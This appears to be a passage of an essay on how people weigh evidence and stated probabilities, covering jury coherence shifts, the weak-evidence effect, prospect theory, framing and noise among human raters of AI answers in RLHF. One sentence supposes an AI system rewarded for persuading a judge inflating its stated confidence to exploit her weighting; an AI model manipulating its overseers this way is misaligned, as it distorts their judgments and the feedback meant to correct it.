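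The curve may explain an old observation about real juries. In 1966 Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel proposed the *liberation hypothesis*, that ambiguous evidence frees jurors to consider other things, such as a defendant's record. *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence* (2023), an essay for teachers of trial advocacy, quotes a study that found outside influences were strongest in ambiguous cases. But Pearson and colleagues point out that this could happen without jurors changing how they reason. An earlier conviction could add the same ten points to every case and still change the verdict only in those near the cut-off. The essay also reports that the variety of the prosecution's evidence affected verdicts more than its strength did, much as people in the card experiments registered the direction of a card better than its weight.

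### Evidence that shifts to fit the verdict

In a 1999 study, the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon found that changing one item of evidence affected how people judged the others, which should not happen if each item adds a fixed number of points. They had students decide a libel case in which a software company, Quest, sued an investor who had posted a damaging message about it on an electronic bulletin board. The case raised several separate questions, including whether the message was true, whether it caused the company's collapse, and whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper, whose publisher is responsible for its contents, or more like a telephone network.

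Before seeing the case, the students rated how far they agreed with each argument on its own. They then read the case, reached a verdict and rated the arguments again. Their first answers to the different questions were largely unrelated. Afterward, students who found for Quest tended to agree with Quest's side on everything, and those who found for the investor tended to agree with his. Their opinions moved together even on questions with no bearing on each other, such as what caused a company's collapse and whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper. When asked to recall their original ratings, the students remembered them as closer to their new positions than they had been. A juror whose memory shifts in this way may sincerely report that she held her final view all along.

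Psychologists call these changes *coherence shifts*. In a 2001 follow-up, Simon, Holyoak and others found them even in students who had put off deciding, so the shifts don't occur only when people are justifying a verdict they have already given.

In Holyoak and Simon's explanation, the possible verdicts and the pieces of evidence form a network. Items that fit together strengthen each other, and items that conflict weaken each other. Evidence pushes a juror toward a verdict, and the verdict she leans toward also changes how strong the evidence looks to her. The process continues until the network is stable.

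A small model with invented numbers shows how this could turn a smooth judgment into a jump. Say there are five items of evidence with a combined strength of *S* in log-odds, and the juror starts out neutral. If *p* is her current belief in guilt, she reads each item as stronger by *w*(2*p* − 1). That adjustment is zero at 50% and negative when she leans toward innocence. Her belief settles where

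ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *S* + 5*w*(2*p* − 1)

When *w* is zero, she believes exactly what the evidence supports. At 0.2, if the evidence supports 60%, her belief is about 68%. Above 0.4, she can no longer stay undecided, because any slight leaning reinforces itself. At 0.6, her belief is about 7% if the evidence supports 49%, and about 93% if it supports 51%.

In the same model, a juror who already leans strongly toward guilt is hard to move back. With *w* at 0.6, her belief stays above 78% until the evidence alone supports only about 40%, then drops sharply. Experiments by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo suggest that early leanings do have a similar effect. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports their finding that jurors' tentative leanings biased how they viewed new evidence.

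Simon, Snow and Read (2004) tested the effect of a single item more directly. They changed one piece of evidence in a theft case and found that ratings of the other evidence shifted to match it.

Coherence shifts also complicate studies that treat evidence as the cause of the verdict. In *The impact of individual differences on jurors' note taking during trials*, each additional incriminating item that mock jurors recalled was associated with double the odds of a guilty verdict, and each additional item in the defendant's favor with roughly half the odds. The items jurors remembered may have influenced their verdicts, or jurors may have been more likely to remember evidence that supported the verdict they chose.

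Not everything spreads through a case in this way. In the experiments in *Justice at Risk?*, participants learned how likely the defendant was to reoffend, but there was no sign that this changed how incriminating they found the witnesses or the police line-up. The straight-line ratings in Pearson's study also fit badly with strong coherence shifts, though Pearson says in the Duke Chronicle's *Jurors more likely to convict on same level of evidence* (2018) that people tend to ignore or play down evidence against their preferred conclusion. His participants read 33 brief cases with one-line evidence and perhaps had little to reinterpret. A long case full of ambiguous arguments, like the one about Quest, gives readers much more to reinterpret.

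### Weak evidence that backfires

People in the card experiments overreacted to weak evidence but moved in the right direction. When evidence is presented in words, people sometimes move in the wrong direction. In October 2010, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked people how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives. Some participants first read that a Republican in a close race in Colorado had won a newspaper's endorsement. They rated the likelihood of a Republican House win at 56.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.8 among people who did not read about the endorsement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013). A separate group had agreed that the endorsement favored a Republican win.

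This is the *weak evidence effect*, and it also appeared when money was at stake. Brown University (2011) describes bets that offered participants $10 for certain or $30 if a prediction came true. Someone who cares only about average winnings should gamble if the chance is better than one in three. People who had read weak supporting evidence gambled less often than people who hadn't, both on the election and on whether milk would spoil in a fridge left without power for 30 minutes.

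Fernbach and his co-authors think that people who read about one cause focus on it and neglect the others. People who read about a single endorsement, for example, overlook the better reasons for expecting a Republican win that they would have thought of on their own.

The effect could matter in court, where forensic scientists often have to present evidence of modest strength. They can express that strength as a *likelihood ratio*, which works like a Bayes factor. For example, a shoeprint might be 4.5 times as likely if the suspect's shoe made it as it would be if another shoe did. Someone who initially thought the two shoes equally likely to have made the print should then put the chance that it was the suspect's at 82%.

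In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) had 494 people read a summary of a theft trial. An expert gave weak, moderate or strong evidence against the defendant, and stated its strength either as a number or in the words a professional body recommends. Participants changed their beliefs far less than Bayes' rule requires, and weak evidence of guilt tended to make them less convinced that the defendant was guilty. A second experiment with 411 people gave the same result, but only for evidence against the defendant. In both experiments, the reversal was clearest when the expert used words. This is a wording effect, because the number and the words stand for evidence of the same strength. For example, a ratio of 4.5 is "weak or limited" evidence in the official wording, according to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic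 reports*.

In 2014 Martire and co-authors also tested a table and a visual scale, with 404 participants. Plain numbers still protected best against the reversal. But in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (2025), Morrison, Bali and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and concluded that research hasn't yet settled which format people understand best.

Verbal scales also create jumps before the evidence reaches a juror, so her judgment would jump even if she responded perfectly smoothly to what she heard. On one scale that Morrison and colleagues reproduce, a ratio from 2 up to 10 counts as "weak support" and one from 10 up to 100 as "moderate support". Two shoeprints with ratios of 9 and 11 therefore get different labels, while ratios of 11 and 99 get the same one. Some experts have proposed a similar procedure for measurements such as chemical composition, in which they would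 first decide whether two samples are close enough to "match" and then report how often a random sample would match. A tiny difference near the limit turns a match into a non-match, which forensic statisticians call the "cliff-edge effect".

### Hearing the other side

McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, ran four experiments on how confidence changes when people hear both sides, using whole cases rather than single facts. If people considered a case weakly supportive of its side when they judged it alone, hearing it as a reply often made them more confident in the other side. The stronger the first case, the more likely a weak reply was to have this effect.

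McKenzie and colleagues explain this with a reference point. People judge a case against a fairly demanding standard of what a case should contain, and a case that falls short counts against the side that made it. In a simple version of the model, belief changes by

η × (*s* − *R*)

where *s* is the strength of the case, *R* is now the reference point, and η sets how much people react. Suppose η is 0.5 and *R* is 0.3. A case with a strength of 0.5 raises belief by 10 percentage points, but a case with a strength of 0.2 lowers it by 5. A strong opening case can raise the standard for the reply. The curve itself is smooth and has no jump. It just crosses zero in the wrong place, so a small improvement in a mediocre reply can turn a loss into a gain.

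Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) argue in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* that this kind of backfire can be sensible. Someone who chooses what evidence to show you will normally show you the best they have, so if it is weak, the rest is probably no better.

They tested the idea with a game about five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant wants the judge to conclude that the average is over 5 inches, and the other wants the opposite. Each can see all five sticks and reveals one. Suppose the first contestant reveals a 6-inch stick. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the average is over 5 inches depends heavily on how the contestant chose it:

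| Stick revealed | Chance of a long average if the stick was picked at random | Chance of a long average if it is the longest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 58% | 4% |
| 7 inches | 66% | 29% |
| 8 inches | 73% | 59% |
| 9 inches | 80% | 80% |

A judge who expects the contestant's best stick should therefore respond much more steeply, and one extra inch can change the judgment by 30 points. In the terms of the debate proofs, correct reasoning here produces a large change in the output from a modest change in the input.

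Barnett and colleagues asked 723 people which stick they thought each contestant would reveal, then showed each person a stick and asked for a rating, with 50 as neutral. Two thirds of the participants had expected the strongest stick. When they saw one that only just favored the contestant, their ratings averaged 34.7, on the opposite side of neutral. The other third's ratings averaged 50.1. Most people who expected an advocate's best evidence seem to have moved in the direction the theory predicts, but by much less than the table would justify.

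The researchers measured people's expectations instead of assigning them, so the difference might come from something else about the two groups, such as how much thought they gave to the game. Their model fit the ratings only slightly better than the reference-point model. It also can't explain Fernbach's results very well, since the endorsement came from a questionnaire rather than someone arguing for the Republicans.

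Like the judge of the sticks, a judge who reads both sides of an AI debate knows that each debater picked its own evidence. If there is only modest evidence for the true answer, a debater who presents that evidence honestly could make the judge doubt the answer. This is less of a worry in the caffeine protocol, where raters answer a single disputed question instead of weighing the debaters' cases against each other. Staying silent would not necessarily help the honest debater, because a judge who expects each side to use its best evidence should trust a debater who presents none even less than one who presents a 6-inch stick.

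## Gambles with stated probabilities: certainty and framing

Jurors and card players have to estimate a probability before they can act on it, and the card experiments showed how people misread weak and strong evidence when they make that estimate. In a gamble, an experimenter can tell people the probability. If their choices still respond unevenly to small changes in that probability, the cause must be how they use a probability they already have.

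Under *expected utility*, the standard economic theory of choice, a person multiplies what each prize is worth to her by its probability and adds up the results. Raising her chance of a prize by one percentage point is therefore worth the same to her whether it goes from 50% to 51% or from 99% to 100%.

### The certainty effect

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between hypothetical gambles. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and a family's monthly income was then about 3,000. They asked 95 people the first two questions and 72 people the last two.

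| Riskier option | Safer option | Chose the riskier | Chose the safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 for certain | 20% | 80% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 65% | 35% |
| 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 2,400 for certain | 18% | 82% |
| 33% chance of 2,500 | 34% chance of 2,400 | 83% | 17% |

Someone who takes the certain 3,000 in the first question must value it at more than 80% of what 4,000 is worth to her. Dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change the comparison, so she should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second question, but most people switched to the larger prize.

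In each of the last two questions, the riskier option lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point in return for a 33% chance of an extra 100. Only 18% of participants chose it when it cut their chance of winning from 100% to 99%, but 83% chose it when it cut the chance from 34% to 33%. Kahneman and Tversky called this the *certainty effect*.

The effect also appears when probabilities aren't stated. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 156 money managers hypothetical bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones stock index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that paid $75,000 for a large rise, nothing for a rise in a narrow band just below that, and $25,000 otherwise. The second problem removed the $25,000 from both options whenever the index rose less than 30 points, and 77% took the riskier bet. Every manager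 answered both problems, and 53% switched.

### A curve for stated odds

To describe such choices, Tversky and Kahneman replaced each probability *p* with a *decision weight*, the importance a person gives that probability when she chooses. For a gamble with a single prize, the weight is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values produce a curve that is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula separately to each of 25 graduate students, and the median γ for gains was 0.61.

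| Change in the stated chance of winning | Decision weight added when γ = 0.61 |
|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 0.055 |
| 10% to 11% | 0.009 |
| 50% to 51% | 0.005 |
| 90% to 91% | 0.014 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.041 |
| 99% to 100% | 0.088 |

Each of these steps would add 0.010 if people weighted probabilities correctly. On the curve, the last percentage point counts about 17 times as much as the one just above the middle.

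The curve reproduces the switch in the first two gambles. The students' median answers imply that 3,000 is worth about 78% as much as 4,000, rather than 75%, because each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. An 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, so the 80% chance of 4,000 scores lower than the certain 3,000, which scores 0.78. At the lower odds, the 20% chance of 4,000 scores 0.26 and the 25% chance of 3,000 scores 0.29 × 0.78, or 0.23, so the 4,000 gamble is preferred. The chance of winning 4,000 would have to reach about 94% to match a certain 3,000, although the average winnings are equal at 75%.

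Tversky and Kahneman trusted the formula only between 5% and 95%, so the 0.088 figure for the last point is an extrapolation. Their raw results suggest a smaller increase. The students' repeated choices between a gamble and various certain sums showed how much each gamble was worth to them. The median student valued a 99% chance of $200 at $188, so the last percentage point was worth $12, compared with less than $1.40 for each point between 50% and 90%. After allowing for the declining value of extra dollars, the $188 implies a weight of about 0.95. The last point therefore adds about 0.05, which is still five times the 0.01 it would add if weights matched probabilities.

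Tversky and Kahneman's results don't show whether the weight jumps at certainty, because they tested no probabilities between 99% and 100%. A smooth but very steep curve would fit the results as well as a sudden drop just below 100%. The formula has no jump, since the weight approaches 1 as the probability approaches 100%, though its slope grows without limit. Tversky and Kahneman warned that the function is not well-behaved near its ends, where people may greatly overweight a tiny probability or ignore it.

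The students' answers were also noisy. When they valued six of the gambles again in a different session, their two sets of cash values had an average correlation of only 0.55. Even so, 22 of the 25 students individually showed the full pattern of taking risks for unlikely gains, avoiding risks for likely gains, and doing the opposite with losses.

Steepness depends on the scale here too. For a gamble, the right scale is plain probability, because each extra percentage point adds the same amount to the average payout. On that scale, the decision weight rises faster between 98% and 99% than between 50% and 51%. In log-odds, it rises only about half as much per unit of evidence between 98% and 99% as it does between 50% and 51%. Certainty is infinitely far from 99% in log-odds, so a judge who treats "certain" as very different from "99% likely" may be reasonable about what it takes to establish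 a claim and still be wrong about how much to pay for a gamble.

### The original questions in 19 countries

An international team put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and published the results in 2020. Of the 16 questions that had originally produced a clear majority, 15 did so again in the same direction. The exception was the choice between a 20% chance of the larger prize and a 25% chance of the smaller one, which this time split people almost evenly.

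The certainty effect appeared in all 19 countries. Most people still took the certain 2,400 and then preferred the 33% chance of 2,500 to the 34% chance of 2,400, with the amounts adjusted to local currency. Random answers alone can't produce that reversal, because they move both results toward an even split but not past it.

However, 77% of the effects across all the questions and countries were smaller than in 1979. The team also compared each person's answers to related questions. About 47% of the pairs of answers fitted prospect theory but not expected utility, 44% fitted both and 9% fitted neither. So raising a probability from 99% to 100% changes many people's choices, but many others treat that increase like any other percentage point.

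### The same pattern without risk

A flat response to odds between 10% and 90% might reflect how people feel about risk, or only the difficulty of the calculation. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, separated these explanations by removing the risk. In the main experiment, 184 people put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and the other ten were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one randomly chosen box. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain, so any other valuation of the mirror is a mistake.

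People made that mistake in a familiar direction, overvaluing both lotteries and mirrors when 10 or 25 boxes held money and undervaluing both when 75 or 90 did. Across the gains and the matching losses, the pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who showed it strongly in one tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity, the effort of combining several numbers into one value.

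Simplifying the arithmetic by describing the odds with four boxes instead of 100 left the results much the same. The method of asking mattered far more. In the main experiment, people chose between the boxes and a list of certain amounts. Switching to another standard method changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, so a curve measured this way partly reflects how the question was asked.

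The research blog Data Colada published a critique of Oprea's studies, based on a reanalysis by Uri Simonsohn, Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Participants had first answered comprehension questions about how lotteries and mirrors paid, and 75% made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was at or close to its exact worth, while lotteries still showed the usual pattern. Across Oprea's studies, 21% of participants gave at least one incoherent pair of valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

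Confusion can produce the same pattern as a probability weighting curve. A 10% share of $25 is worth $2.50, and most of the available answers are higher. A 90% share is worth $22.50, and most of the answers are lower. Someone who answers carelessly will therefore overvalue the first and undervalue the second, even with no view about probability.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that the result depends on using the median. Among the same error-free participants, the average valuation of mirrors still differed from their true value in the usual direction. The median can be accurate while the average is off if many people give the exact value and most of the others err in the same direction.

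Oprea also pointed out that about three quarters of the errors went in the direction prospect theory predicts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who picked values at random between $0 and $25 would err in that direction just over 80% of the time, averaged over shares of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors has a similar problem, since a careless participant is likely to be careless about both.

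A choice between two options avoids the pull toward the middle of a scale. In an experiment of this kind by Wu, described by Data Colada, people were more willing to take the risk when the gain was unlikely than when it was likely, but showed no such difference with mirrors. The result favors the critics, though only half the participants took the 10% lottery, and prospect theory would predict a majority.

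Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but draws the opposite conclusion. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general principles of perception, such as how people respond to changes in brightness or temperature, and never regarded the distortions as rational. Finding the same distortions without risk would therefore support the theory. Wakker also thinks better-designed experiments will find them.

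The dispute is about the flat middle of the curve, which both sides agree gets flatter when people find a task hard or confusing. The certainty effect holds whichever side is right, because it was found in choices between two options and Oprea tested no probability above 90%.

### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

People's choices can also change when the odds stay exactly the same. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs:

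- **Program A:** 200 people will be saved.
- **Program B:** There is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

Another 155 people read the same story with different descriptions:

- **Program C:** 400 people will die.
- **Program D:** There is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. But 72% of the first group chose the certain program, compared with 22% of the second.

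The curves from the 1992 money gambles reproduce this reversal. If saving all 600 people has a value of 1, saving 200 for certain has a value of 0.38 and the gamble 0.34, so the certain option is better. If losing all 600 counts as a loss of 1, losing 400 for certain counts as a loss of 0.70 and the gamble as a loss of 0.56, so the gamble is better. Certainty makes a gain more attractive and a loss harder to accept, and the wording determines whether a reader sees a gain or a loss.

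Later experiments found a smaller effect. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. The standardized effect size was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. If choices were split about evenly overall, an effect of 0.60 would mean a gap of about 29 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with 50 in 1981.

Some of that gap may come from how readers interpret the sentences. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader could take it as "at least 200". "400 people will die" could also mean "at least 400". On those readings, A is better than C, and preferring A is not a mistake. David Mandel tested this in 2014 and found that most people read the numbers as minimums. The framing effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly" and returned when he wrote "at least".

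Other researchers have found framing effects that ambiguity can't explain. In 2016, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin taught people with examples and quizzes that saving 200 of 600 means that 400 die. Those who understood this still chose differently under the two wordings. Another flaw in the standard problem is that the gamble describes both possible outcomes, while the certain option mentions only the people saved or only the people who die. Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou (2024) concluded that this mismatch produces part of the effect. In a replication and extension, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) found that correcting the mismatch doesn't entirely remove the effect.

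A gap of 29 points is very large for a debate protocol that treats people as a source of yes-or-no answers. With a gap that large, the K-Lipschitz condition guarantees nothing once *K* reaches 4. The disease problem is an extreme case, though, because its two options save the same number of people on average and neither is correct. Questions of fact give a judge more to base an answer on, but experiments on labeling offensive text show that wording can change those answers too.

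### When an AI system states its confidence

When an AI system's answer comes with a stated confidence of 90%, the person judging it faces something like a gamble with stated probabilities. A nurse checking a chatbot's answer, for example, has to decide how much weight to give that number and, unlike a player in a gambling experiment, whether to believe it.

Mark Steyvers and co-authors (2025) measured how people respond to confidence expressed in words. Participants read language models' answers to factual questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

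The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, with phrases ranging from unsure to sure. People's estimates rose with the stated confidence and came closer to the answers' actual accuracy. But the wording had only three levels, too few to tell whether each person's estimates rose steadily or different people jumped at different phrases. The phrases also have no fixed distance between them, so we can't say whether the step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" is larger than the next one.

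Trust in the system as a whole doesn't necessarily rise with its stated confidence. Zhengtao Xu, Tianqi Song and Yi-Chieh Lee (2025) divided 156 people into groups that worked with a model expressing high, medium or low uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty. Each person met only one level, so the experiment can't show how someone would react if a single assistant became slightly more confident from one answer to the next.

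How a system expresses doubt also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. If the two kinds of phrase express the same degree of doubt, this is a wording effect, and developers could change how much people rely on a system by switching between first-person and impersonal phrases.

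Jingshu Li and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. Telling people right away whether each decision was correct weakened the effect. Without such feedback, a person's stated confidence may partly reflect how confident the AI sounded.

These results fit a gradual rise in belief as stated confidence increases, at least on average, but they can't rule out sudden jumps. The tests that expressed confidence in words used too few levels, and no published experiment appears to have compared the same person's reliance at closely spaced numbers such as 89%, 90% and 91%, or 98%, 99% and 100%. The gambling results make the top of the range the most interesting to test. If a judge weighted an AI's stated confidence like the odds of a gamble, a system rewarded for persuading her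 would gain more by raising its stated confidence from 99% to 100% than from 50% to 60%. But she might just as well distrust a machine that claims to be certain, and rely on it less at 100% than at 99%.

An abrupt change in reliance could also be sensible. Suppose the nurse is right 80% of the time on her own, and the chatbot's stated confidence is accurate. To be right as often as possible, she should adopt the chatbot's answer only when its stated confidence is above 80%. Her decisions would then switch abruptly at 80% without any jump in her beliefs, so an experiment on reliance needs to collect people's probability estimates as well as their decisions.

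## Raters comparing AI answers: noise, small edits and repeat judgments

Developers usually collect human feedback on a chatbot by showing a rater two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use many of these verdicts to train a *reward model*, which can score any answer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

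### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has a score of *a* and answer B has a score of *b*, the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher than B's, 88% if it is 2 higher and 95% if it is 3 higher. A's lead in score is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make the verdicts raters gave as probable as possible.

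The formula assumes a smooth response, whatever the raters are like. If seven out of ten nurses prefer A, A gets a lead of 0.85, whether each nurse would always make the same choice or might choose differently next time.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a small edit has a small effect either, because the reward model can give an answer any score. If adding a bulleted list raised an answer's share of the votes from 50% to 88%, the reward model could raise its score by 2 and the formula would still fit.

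### How often raters agree

Two raters guessing at random between two answers would agree half the time. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites early agreement rates of 73–77% for text summaries and 63% for a dataset meant to make chatbots helpful and harmless. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the 63% figure is the agreement between raters and the researchers who built the dataset. When 50 new raters judged pairs from that dataset, they matched its labels 56% of the time.

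Experts judging newer and harder tasks agree at rates in the same range. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal documents at three levels of quality by telling it how good its work should be, then had 51 lawyers compare them. A lawyer's verdict matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what they read.

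*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 comparisons of long AI-written reports, each judged by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation than on the arts. A model that always gave the majority verdict would match about 85% of the individual verdicts, because when two experts disagree, it can still match one of them. The paper's practical ceiling of 71.4% for a model that learns from these verdicts is therefore too low.

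Some datasets report far better agreement because their makers discarded conflicting ratings before measuring it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings for each of more than 40,000 pairs of answers. They kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.89 for the remaining ratings.

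For the earlier HelpSteer2 data, the figure after similar filtering was 0.88. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.39 for unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings and 0.27 for a second unfiltered dataset, MultiPref. The two HelpSteer2 figures come from different rating questions, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but 0.39 is the better guide to how raters behave.

### The same rater on a second pass

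Agreement between raters doesn't show whether each rater is consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier verdicts. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. That is the rate expected from a rater who gives her usual verdict 80% of the time and the opposite one otherwise (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Outright reversals probably accounted for less than the remaining 32%, because a move to "about the same" also counted as a change.

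People chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry curve predicts a difference in this direction, because choices are less certain when two answers are closer in quality. But with so few comparisons, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Raters can also be consistent individually and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair much later with the answers in reverse order, their ratings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. But different raters agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.33). These raters resemble the panel of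 nurses who each apply a consistent cut-off but disagree about where it should be.

Ratings of single answers can vary much more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot replies from 1 to 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Of 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges, each pair rated by one person, 136 (20%) had ratings at least 15 points apart.

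Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of those cases in which the exchanges were identical. They judged that 25 of them, including the greeting, gave people nothing to have a preference about. Another 14 involved something people could reasonably see in two ways, such as a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. PRISM's slider doesn't display a number, so even a rater who remembers her earlier opinion can't aim for the same rating. That could explain a gap of a few points, but not one of 90.

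### Careless errors, near-ties and different tastes

A careless rater makes mistakes even on easy pairs, like an observer who blinks during a vision test. A careful rater wavers when two answers are about equally good. Raters with different tastes each keep giving the same verdict, so their disagreement persists. Repeating both easy and hard pairs would separate these causes of disagreement, but widely used RLHF datasets rarely include repeats, so researchers mostly have to infer the cause from the answers themselves.

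Raters preferred opposite answers in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of those pairs and noted every likely reason for the disagreement.

| Likely reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| The request was ambiguous | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
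| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the raters to judge the pairs again. A rater may have been careless about a pair that also happened to differ in length.

Whether disagreement counts as noise also depends on the question. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) contrast counting how often a name appears in a document, which has one right answer, with deciding whether language is sexist, which draws on a person's own experience. Forcing agreement on the second kind of question can backfire. They retell the story of a research team that defined television violence so tightly that its raters agreed very well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas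 Ranger*.

Clearer instructions remove some disagreement. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions, the share of comparisons without a disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

Averaging across raters doesn't always cancel out their noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

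### Edits that leave the substance alone

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers to make one feature much stronger: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then had it rewrite each answer again without the feature, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

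People chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Lists had a much larger effect on people. Reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and differed from the human majority in only about 15%. If both figures describe the same models, people must have favored the list in at least roughly three quarters of pairs. But across all five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated version. These were large edits, so the experiment can't show whether one extra bullet point has a proportionately small effect.

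In the lawyers' original pairs, the better document was usually also the longer one. Yang and colleagues brought lawyers back for 300 matched comparisons in which a new version of the weaker document reversed the difference in length. The lawyers had originally chosen the better document more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of that excess was associated with length. If length accounts for that much, the lawyers should on balance have favored the weaker document once it was the longer one. Favoring length isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the new versions may have improved as they grew.

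Raters' scores also depend on the order of the answers and on whether they read or hear them. Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people rate each answer in a pair from 1 to 100, either as text or as speech with the same words. The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher than the first. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 4.9 points higher in text and 3.5 points higher in speech. When the researchers averaged about nine ratings per answer, the same answer won in text and speech for only 53 of 100 prompts. Many of those pairs were close, so noise alone would have changed some winners, but a statistical test also showed that the medium shifted preferences by different amounts for different prompts.

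The available figures on confident tone are correlations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found almost no link between cautious phrases and ratings (0.05 points), while refusals and disclaimers were associated with a loss of 2.1 points. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a gain of 5.6 points, and the same increase in lists and headings with a gain of 1.9. Adding cautious phrases to an otherwise identical answer might still change its rating, since chatbots may hedge mostly where raters think they should. The effect of formatting is also hard to isolate. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site where users vote on chatbot answers, points out that stronger models may write better answers and also organize them more clearly.

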